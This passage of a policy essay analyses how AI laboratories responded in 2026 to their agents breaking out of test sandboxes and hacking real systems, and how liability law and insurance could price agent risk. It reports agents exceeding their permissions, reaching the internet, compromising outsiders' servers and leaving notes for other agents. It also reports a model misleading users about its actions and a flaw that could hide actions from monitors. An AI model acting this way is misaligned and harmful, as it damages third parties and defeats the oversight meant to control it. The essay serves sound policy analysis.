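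Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and some safeguards for the highest levels might be beyond any single company. In place of the pledge, it now publishes safety goals that it calls nonbinding and grades its own progress towards them. It also reports on its models' risks every three to six months, sometimes with outside reviewers.

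The old policy worked while its requirements were manageable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version, and Anthropic met the requirements of the third level in May 2025 with a burden it considered reasonable. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it reached the levels where keeping that promise might have required the company to stop.

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone can still be right. Suppose the next major model carries a 5% risk of disaster if Anthropic finishes first and a 20% risk if a rival does, and each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 12.5%. If a pause would cut Anthropic's own risk to 2% but lower its chance of finishing first to 20%, the overall risk would rise to 16.4%. With the other numbers unchanged, pausing alone raises the overall risk whenever the rival's risk is above 7%.

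Nobody knows how much risk a rival poses, and a company that wants to continue has a motive to assume the risk is high. Each laboratory can assume this about the others. The argument also applies only to a race whose outcome depends on how safe the winner is. It does not justify running a dangerous test in an insecure sandbox, because spending two weeks securing the sandbox does not make rivals' tests more dangerous.

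### The break-ins of summer 2026

Several laboratories ran dangerous tests in insecure sandboxes. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and to a user of another service, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI itself. OpenAI reported no damage to its products or its customers' data, so the victims other than OpenAI were outsiders who had no part in the test.

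OpenAI took ten weeks from the first warning sign to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates that sign to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server. In late May, staff noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that Hugging Face had already revoked the stolen credentials when OpenAI asked it to do so.

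The company had not taken some ordinary precautions. The sandboxes could reach a shared server that was connected to the internet, and the company did not monitor every run in which models used tools. Staff who had seen the agents' messages in May did not get the information to the people who handled the security alarm in July.

These missed warnings bring the case closer to Vaughan's normalization of deviance, because some staff saw the signs and carried on. But at OpenAI one team saw the problem and another had to deal with it, which looks at least as much like poor communication. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published their own analysis, but it could not settle the question because it did not cover the missed warnings of May and June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had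 asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

Anthropic began to review its test records on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of its incidents two days earlier. It found three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar (2026), a member of Congress who had questioned the company, objected that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

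The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. An outside testing company had mistakenly left internet access open, and the models had been told there was none. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a "single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It had generally checked only a sample of test records, and only afterwards. Anthropic also acknowledged in September that its audits before release had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour. According to Axios, Meta too disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

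### What the companies stopped, and for how long

The table lists the main decisions of 2026, including some that Anthropic made before anyone knew of these incidents.

| When | Decision | Reason given | Incident first? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic keeps its Mythos model from general release | Its hacking ability | No | About four months |
| From April | Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks and moves engineers to security | Faulty tasks, growing exposure to attack | None known | A month for the freeze, longer for the engineers |
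| By 18 August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face, and Astra's hacking ability | Yes | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and riskier training | Its three incidents | Yes | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI restricts access to GPT-6 Astra | Its hacking ability | Not with this model | Open-ended |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | Yes | 11 days |
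| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | No | A successor came out on 17 November |
| November | Anthropic postpones training its next model | A higher safety standard | No | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research but gives no total. The company estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

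Customers noticed little of the pause because work on products continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon and said that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI had reason to hurry. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at 6.7 billion dollars, against more than 11.5 billion for Anthropic, and says that some shareholders were disappointed. The same article cites sceptics who suspected that the pause was marketing, or a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. An outsider can hardly tell either of these from a real safety pause.

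In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model whose hacking ability had worried the company in August. It gave selected organisations access first and kept the model's most advanced hacking functions from the general public. These limits cost OpenAI less than a pause would have, because it could still sell the model for everything else.

OpenAI probably gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The model wrote better than its predecessor and handled complex jobs on its own, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. But in internal tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it went beyond its instructions without asking. OpenAI's head of safety systems said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI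 shelved the model six days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, when a new model of its own would have been especially useful.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, to professional users on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The replacement therefore came about two and a half to seven weeks after the planned release, depending on the October date. It is not known how many customers went to a rival in the meantime.

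OpenAI's September training pause ended on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to test its own defences, and the agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed training after "11 days", as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood described other weaknesses from a trial review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

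### Anthropic's restraint before and after its incidents

Anthropic began its largest effort months before it knew of any break-in. In April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to feature work, and most had done so by early summer. Separately, Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month because staff were producing tasks faster than they could check them. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use, including some that rewarded a model for cheating.

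Anthropic started to worry about hacking at around the same time. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* notes that in early April the company said it would not release Mythos to the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that by holding the model back from February to June, Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", a remark quoted in Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. If he is right, rivals gained from this decision, though he has an interest in making the sacrifice look large.

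After the July disclosures, Anthropic halted hacking tests by outside partners and paused its riskier training. It had resumed the outside tests by 31 August, after "several weeks", according to Reuters. Most of the training had also resumed by then, but some high-risk tasks still awaited human review.

The November delay is harder to judge. On the 30th, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market listing, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Meanwhile, the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and related work, with more than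 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments continued and will make up for part of the lost time.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. But Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or can confirm when training begins. Anthropic had released new versions of two Claude models as recently as 9 November. Customers mostly got what they were waiting for, though Anthropic held back some newer models from general release until it had better filters against misuse.

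Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its October prospectus, as a risk to investors. It treats Anthropic's telling two audiences the same fact as a sign of opportunism. But the disclosure also makes the delay more credible, because a company that invents a fact in a prospectus can face legal action. It also qualifies Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

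Investors did not punish the company for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is poor evidence that investors liked the delay, because an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy it, but a large sell-off would have been hard to miss.

Amodei also introduced a rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. He recommends that the law require the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors. The difference also follows from the February argument, since a company that fears being overtaken will accept a longer wait only if its rivals must wait too.

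### Reputation or embarrassment

The record partly supports the cynical view that laboratories hold back only after an embarrassing incident and return to normal within weeks. In June, OpenAI had the information it needed to stop its test, but it did not stop until July, after another company had been harmed. Anthropic searched its records only after a competitor's admission.

The first repairs were also too hasty. By 8 July OpenAI had rebuilt the server that its agents had misused, but the agents regained access to the internet the same day. In August it spent two weeks on a much more thorough overhaul, but on 20 September another model got out through a configuration error. A short pause can be enough, since some faults take only a few days to fix, but here OpenAI twice resumed work before its sandboxes were secure.

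The cynical view is hard to reconcile with decisions made before any known incident. GPT-6.1 Astra had harmed nobody outside OpenAI, and Anthropic had not yet begun to train its model. The embarrassment of the summer, which had made another failure more damaging, could explain both decisions, but it cannot explain the withholding of Mythos or the 150 engineers, which came earlier.

Those earlier decisions were motivated by self-protection as well as concern for the public. Anthropic said it undertook the April effort because Mythos had become a target for well-funded attackers and the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its engineers restricted access to the models and to customers' data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters. By Anthropic's own account, they overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies, and its models broke into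 outsiders' systems during such evaluations. A company concerned mainly with its own losses would have divided its effort in much the same way.

Staff opinion could plausibly restrain laboratories, because they compete for a small number of researchers who can easily leave. Many Anthropic employees, including some of its leaders, signed a letter in the summer calling for a coordinated slowdown. Exame reports that more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Axios in November, and that employees said some unreleased models might never reach the public. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Managers probably do feel pressure from inside, but this evidence doesn't show that it stopped any particular release. OpenAI's staff had seen the warning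 signs in May, and no pause followed.

The companies also faced legal and political pressure. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents the week OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies may care about their reputations partly because a bad one attracts lawsuits and legislation. If so, they would show less voluntary restraint wherever that threat faded.

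Even the more generous reading covers only part of the problem. None of the eight decisions withdrew an agent that people were already using, and prompt injection was not among the reasons given. A laboratory that delays an unfinished model loses future sales, whereas one that held back an agent until prompt injection was solved would lose existing customers, with no date for getting them back.

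## Liability: making the company pay for harm

When a developer holds back voluntarily, it chooses to protect people whose losses it may never have to pay for. Liability law can remove that choice, because a court that orders a developer to compensate a victim shifts the loss to the developer. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a developer that had to pay for all the damage spent more than twice as much on security as one that had to pay for only a fifth of it.

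Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays whether or not it was careless, though in product cases the victim usually still has to show that the product was defective.

### Precautions and the number of users

The economist Steven Shavell found in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that both rules can lead a company to take the right precautions, but only strict liability also makes it consider the harm those precautions don't prevent when it decides how much to sell.

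Suppose a travel assistant does 20 euros of expected harm to third parties per user per year, and a safeguard that costs 5 euros would halve this. A well-known test of negligence, from the American judge Learned Hand, treats a company as careless if it left out a precaution whose burden *B* was smaller than the expected loss it would have prevented:

$$B < P L$$

Here *P* is the reduction in the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the harm. The safeguard costs 5 euros and prevents 10 euros of expected harm, so a developer that leaves it out is careless.

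| Rule | Developer's cost with the safeguard | Developer's cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 5 euros | 0 |
| Negligence | 5 euros | 20 euros |
| Strict liability | 15 euros (5 for the safeguard, 10 in compensation) | 20 euros |

The developer installs the safeguard under either liability rule, but its costs per user are 10 euros higher under strict liability, and its price will be too. Suppose a million people might use the assistant, and its yearly value to them, after ordinary running costs, is spread evenly from 0 to 50 euros. If the developer adds exactly its own costs to the price, 900,000 people buy under negligence and 700,000 under strict liability. The additional 200,000 users value the assistant at 10 euros on average, but each causes 15 euros of costs. Society therefore loses a million euros a year by serving them, even when the developer has taken every precaution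 a court would require.

Much of the harm from agents can fall on strangers, which favours strict liability. If the harm fell only on users who understood the risk, they would weigh it before buying, and the two rules would give the same result. However, strict liability may make users careless about which accounts they connect, because somebody else pays for the consequences. Courts can limit this by reducing the damages a careless victim receives.

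Negligence also requires a court to decide what reasonable care is. That is easy for a browser that runs months behind on security updates but much harder for CaMeL, because a judge would have to weigh the lost usefulness against attacks whose frequency nobody knows. If the court sets the standard too low, a developer has no legal reason to exceed it or to search for better defences. Under strict liability, the developer makes that judgement itself and saves money whenever it finds a better defence.

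### Harm that the developer does not pay for

These results assume that every victim sues successfully. If only one in five does, installing the 5-euro safeguard saves a developer 2 euros in compensation under strict liability and 4 under negligence, so the developer would leave it out under either rule. Courts could restore the incentive by awarding five times the loss to each victim who wins, but they would have to know roughly how many never sue.

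Victims of a prompt injection may rarely be able to sue, because they can easily fail to notice that the contents of their mailbox were stolen. NTIA, the US government's adviser on telecommunications policy, notes that people harmed by AI often struggle to recognise that a system was involved, let alone prove it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues for strict liability for catastrophic harm partly because the evidence of carelessness is inaccessible outside a few laboratories.

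Even a victim who can trace the harm may find several parties responsible. A court might assign half the blame for a leak to the attacker, 30% to the developer and 20% to the deployer, which gave the agent too much access. If each party owes only its own share and the attacker has vanished, a victim who lost a million euros recovers 500,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full million from the developer, which may then claim back the deployer's share. This protects her better and gives the developer a reason to check how its customers set up their agents. But the developer also pays the attacker's share, which is hard to justify if it could not have prevented the attack.

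The company may also be too small to pay, a problem Shavell examined in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If an agent does 1 billion dollars of harm and its developer has 100 million in assets, the developer can pay for only a tenth of the harm. If the chance of such an incident is 1% a year and a safeguard would halve it, the safeguard prevents 5 million dollars of expected harm a year. Under strict liability, it saves the developer only 500,000, so the developer will spend no more than that on it. Under negligence, the developer will spend up to 1 million, because taking reasonable care frees it from liability altogether. Negligence can therefore lead small companies to take more care than strict liability does, but neither rule would lead this developer to install the safeguard if it cost 3 million dollars.

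This limit hardly affects a company as rich as Anthropic, except in a catastrophe. It matters much more for start-ups that build agents on rented models, and for volunteers such as OpenClaw's creator. Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy. Making the AI system itself the defendant would not help unless someone also gave it money to pay damages. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, raised legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical option", according to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025). It was worried about "liability gaps" in which no person or company is liable, but it did not propose the change.

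### How contracts move the bill

When the victim is a business customer, its contract with the developer may matter more than either rule. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, expects the chain of contracts to govern many commercial cases, so that negligence claims may be rare in practice. Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Consults On Draft Legal Statement* summarises the taskforce's draft.

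Those contracts can strongly favour the developer. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that one of the biggest developers updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The Future of Life Institute complains that such terms burden small companies that can hardly test or repair the model.

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so a stranger whose documents leaked can still sue the developer. But the contract may contain an indemnity, a promise by the customer to repay the developer for such claims. If the consultant's employer has signed one and can pay, it bears the full cost of a successful lawsuit over her travel assistant, instead of the developer.

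In theory, shifting liability to customers by contract need not weaken security. A customer that takes on 10 euros of expected liability per user will pay 10 euros less for the agent, so the developer still earns more by making it safer. This works only if customers know how risky each agent is, and most developers publish too little for them to judge. Customers also cannot retrain a model they rent, so the contract can make them pay for faults that the developer has more control over.

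Some proposed laws would void such terms. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model product liability bill that would bar developers from using business contracts to offload their liability. In March 2026, US Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft that would make terms unenforceable if they "unreasonably limit liability" (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*).

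### The European Union's directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends strict liability to software, including software that runs on the developer's servers, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

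Several provisions fit agents well:

- A product can be defective because it is vulnerable to attack, and the manufacturer owes no less because a hacker exploited the weakness.
- Warnings do not make a defective product safe, and manufacturers have to allow for users' foreseeable lapses of concentration.
- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce, and for failing to supply necessary security updates.
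- Courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence, or if the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult and a defect is likely.
- No contract can limit what the manufacturer owes an injured person.

But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of damage. If the consultant's travel assistant were defective, the results would be roughly these:

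| What the assistant does | Does the directive give a right to compensation? |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photos that she cannot restore for free | Yes |
| Deletes her employer's client files | No, because the data are for professional use |
| Pays for a hotel that does not exist | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Sends her passport details to a thief | No, because a leak is not destruction of data |

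Other laws may help her in the last three cases. Data protection law, for example, provides compensation for leaks. But the directive does not cover the theft of private information, which is the central danger of prompt injection. If the agent erased a mailbox that she uses partly for work, the directive would not cover that loss either, because it excludes any data used for professional purposes.

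It is also unclear whether a weakness to prompt injection makes an agent defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, and a developer could argue that nobody can expect immunity when no agent has it. A separate defence protects manufacturers if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence looks weak here because researchers have described prompt injection since 2022, and being unable to fix a known defect is not enough to establish the defence.

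Free software that volunteers supply outside any business is exempt, so OpenClaw in its original form would probably have been exempt. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. Agents on sale before the deadline are exempt too, but a substantially modified product counts as a new one. An assistant that receives a much more capable model might therefore lose its exemption within months.

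The directive will have little effect on business software. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) concludes that online software sold only to businesses falls largely outside it, and many agents are software of this kind.

### The British consultation

The EU directive does not apply in Great Britain, although Northern Ireland has to implement it. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission began consulting on similar changes. In *Product liability*, it provisionally proposes that software and AI systems count as products and that people be compensated for destroyed data. The consultation was still open on 4 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Law Commission Consults On Proposals For Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026), and runs until 14 January 2027. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and the government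 would then have to decide whether to legislate.

The most original proposal is for cases where a defect is exceptionally hard to prove. As Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* describes it, the company could accept the alleged defect and pay damages starting at 50%, or try to rebut a presumption that the product was defective. On a claim worth £1 million, it would pay about £500,000 if it accepted and the full million if it contested and lost. Leaving legal costs aside, it should contest only if it thinks its chance of winning is better than even. The company usually knows its product best, so its choice would be some evidence of whether the product was defective. But the Commission, like the EU, would exclude data leaks.

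### Lawsuits and bills in the United States

The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules. On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify the penalty (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

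Existing law may well be too weak to make companies pay for harm their agents cause. The main federal hacking law applies to intentional access, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that current law may hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

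Weil's warning is about the hardest cases. Companies can already be liable for carelessness, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong answer. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead, but did not rule that the company was liable. After the break-ins of 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI under California's hacking and unfair competition laws, Dickinson Wright reports. The case could show how far existing law applies when an agent acts on its own.

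Members of Congress have offered several ways to fill the gaps. None was law on 9 November 2026.

| Proposal | When would a developer have to pay? | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design, failure to warn, a broken warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Senate bill from 2025 |
| Blackburn's Trump America AI Act | Negligence, strict liability or a broken warranty | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
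| AI Agent Accountability Act | It knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Senators' bill, October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Its agent causes harm, even if it took reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. The bill is essentially a negligence rule for hacking, with criminal penalties. It would also cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Murphy said the heads of large AI companies would have to develop responsibly or "face prison time". Prison could deter executives even when their company is too small to pay for the harm. The bill would do less about an agent that books the wrong flight while staying within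 its permissions, because that is not hacking.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act comes closer to strict liability. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The AI LEAD Act would let a deployer ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). If the developer cannot pay, the victim can still sue the deployer, which gives deployers a reason to avoid suppliers that might go bankrupt.

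A small exemption could undo much of this. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework in which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. If courts treated a hostile web page as third-party misuse, developers would escape liability for nearly every prompt injection. The EU directive, by contrast, does not excuse developers merely because a hacker was involved.

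### Objections and replies

Critics object that liability slows innovation. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) describes the best-known precedent, Section 230, a 1996 American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Many people credit the law with making the modern Internet possible. Schonander and MacCarthy argue that it also let platforms spread disinformation and harm children, and that Congress should not repeat the mistake with AI.

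The objection is sound where a company would pay for all the harm but collect only some of the benefit. Suppose an agent earns its developer $4 million a year, gives users $6 million in benefits they do not pay for, and does $5 million in expected harm. Society gains overall, but a strictly liable developer would lose $1 million and withdraw the agent unless it could charge users more. A negligence rule would avoid this because a careful developer would owe nothing. But uncertainty about liability can itself slow adoption. The Law Commission warned that such uncertainty may make AI risks harder to insure, and the EU expects clearer rules to encourage the use of AI.

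Liability may also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a big judgment. For the largest harms, a small company can have the advantage because it risks only what it owns. Contracts that push liability onto customers already burden small businesses, so a law that voided those terms would help many of them. The EU also lets a manufacturer agree not to reclaim compensation from a small software maker whose component it uses. The injured person can still sue either company.

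Uncertain causation is harder to resolve. If courts demand firm proof, most victims of mailbox theft will get nothing, but if courts presume causation too readily, developers will pay for thefts that had other causes. The British proposal of 50% splits the error between the parties without removing it. Better logs would help more. The EU gives companies a reason to keep them, because a court can presume that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires.

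Finally, a company that expects a lawsuit may hide an incident. If disclosure would cost it 10 million dollars in compensation, and victims would otherwise find out only one time in five, hiding the incident costs 2 million on average. Disclosure becomes cheaper only if the extra penalty for concealment exceeds 40 million. Liability for negligence can also discourage testing, because a test that reveals a danger creates evidence that the company knew about it. The Hawley–Murphy bill reduces this problem by also covering dangers that a developer had reason to know about. Under strict liability, knowing about a fault doesn't increase the compensation a company owes, so it has more reason to look for faults.

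NTIA raises the possibility of safe harbours, or legal protection, for companies that disclose incidents. A safe harbour that removed victims' right to compensation would leave them with the loss, but a narrower one could waive fines and still let victims sue. Disclosure can also help a company in court. In the California case, OpenAI cites the technical report it published about its agents' attack as evidence of responsible conduct.

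## Insurance and certification: putting a price on the risk

An insurer charges a company for risk in advance, while a court makes it pay only after someone has suffered harm and sued. If an insured company leaves out a safeguard, its next premium may therefore be higher.

### A premium that falls with better security

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the ways insurers can encourage care. They can inspect a customer, charge less for a lower risk, leave the customer to pay part of each loss, and refuse anyone who falls below a minimum standard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, so his employer gains if the idea catches on. He is also the lead author of a longer report with contributors from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic. There, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in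 *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a pricing formula that amounts to

$$\text{premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{adjustments}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

Exposure is how much the customer uses the agent. The adjustments cover the system's design, the customer's industry and the danger of many claims at once.

Suppose a travel agency's booking agent has a 2% chance a year of a breach that would cost the agency 1 million euros. The expected loss is 20,000 euros a year. With a margin of 20% of the premium and no adjustments, the insurer charges 25,000 euros. A safeguard that halves the risk would halve the premium, saving the agency 12,500 euros a year. If the safeguard costs 10,000, the agency should install it.

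This works only if the insurer gives full credit for the safeguard. According to Trout and colleagues, American malpractice insurers gave anaesthetists discounts of 15–25% for adopting new safety practices. A 20% discount would save the travel agency 5,000 euros, so the agency would do better to skip the safeguard, even though it halves the risk.

The premium also covers only what the agency would have to pay, so insurance can pass on the incentive that liability law creates but can't replace it. If four in five victims never sue, expected claims fall to a fifth, and so does the largest discount the insurer can offer.

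### Too few claims to learn from

To set the right discount, an insurer has to know how much a safeguard reduces risk. Learning this from claims data would take a long time. If a safeguard halves a 2% yearly risk, the insurer would have to follow about 2,300 customers with it and 2,300 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual statistical threshold.

By then the agents would have changed. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so old claims soon become a poor guide to future ones. Individual claims are also hard to learn from. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* reports that when OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's inbox, it was difficult to reconstruct what the agent had done and why.

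Insurers have covered risks with little data before. Those that insured the first nuclear power stations estimated one serious accident in 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government report of the time estimated one in 20,000 years, but a later study found the insurers' figure roughly right. The insurers relied on engineers who inspected the plants, and Trout and colleagues want tests of AI agents to serve the same purpose.

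But the results of agent tests can differ as widely as those of the two sets of attacks on GPT-5.5. An insurer that relied on the more favourable result would charge almost nothing to cover prompt injection.

### One flaw, thousands of claims

Insurance is cheapest when customers' losses are unrelated. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of making a 1-million-euro claim. It expects to pay 10 million euros a year, and if the claims are independent, 20 million will cover them in more than 99.8% of years.

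Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same model, and the only danger is a flaw that hits them all at once, again with a 1% chance. The insurer still pays an average of 10 million euros a year, but in the bad year it owes 1 billion. If investors want 5% a year on the money they set aside for claims, the reserve costs 50 million a year instead of 1 million. The premium, before other costs, rises from 11,000 euros per customer to 60,000.

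Shared risk also weakens the reward for caution. Halving the chance of a claim would cut the premium by about half when claims are independent, but only from 60,000 to 55,000 when everyone depends on one model, because the insurer still needs the billion in reserve.

The market lies between these extremes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, but each offers several model families, and most companies that build on these models keep a second supplier ready. For now, insurers protect themselves by setting low coverage limits and excluding losses that begin with a failure of the underlying model.

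An exclusion for model failures could remove the cover an agent's owner most needs. Prompt injection exploits how a model reads text, so an insurer might call the resulting leak a model failure. The owner might answer that the leak happened because it had given the agent too much access. Without detailed logs, neither could prove its case.

Insurers and customers can even dispute how many losses occurred, as the law firm Stewarts points out in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). For example, an agent might leak the files of 100 clients, each of whom claims 100,000 euros, under a policy that pays up to 1 million euros per event after the customer has paid the first 100,000. The insurer would pay 1 million euros if the leak counted as one event, but nothing if it counted as 100.

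### Companies that take less care once insured

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. If the travel agency has full cover and the insurer cannot tell whether it installed the safeguard, the agency saves nothing by spending 10,000 euros on it. If the agency must pay a quarter of every claim, the safeguard saves it 2,500 euros in expected losses. That is still less than the safeguard costs, so the insurer has to check that the agency installed it.

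The formal model in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) gives a similar result for the company that provides the agent. If insurance covers all losses and the provider owes nothing, the provider spends as little on safety as it can. Insured users may also give their agents more dangerous work.

Trout accepts that insurance weakens the incentive to be careful, but argues that it still reduces harm overall when inspection and pricing more than make up for this. He expects the greatest benefit from insuring catastrophes that harm people outside the market, because customers put little pressure on companies to prevent those.

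### What insurers offered in 2026

Most insurers had not priced the risk from agents. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is "silent", meaning it falls under older policies that neither include nor exclude AI (Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*).

Many insurers began with exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies, the ordinary business insurance for injuries and damage to others. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI, as National Law Review explains. Verisk's definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create text or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk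 to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, so it seems to apply to agents. Verisk is considering a separate exclusion for them.

Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write these forms, could not say how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). AIG can use them but says it adopts all the standard forms automatically. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called exclusions a "backward step" and told insurers it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

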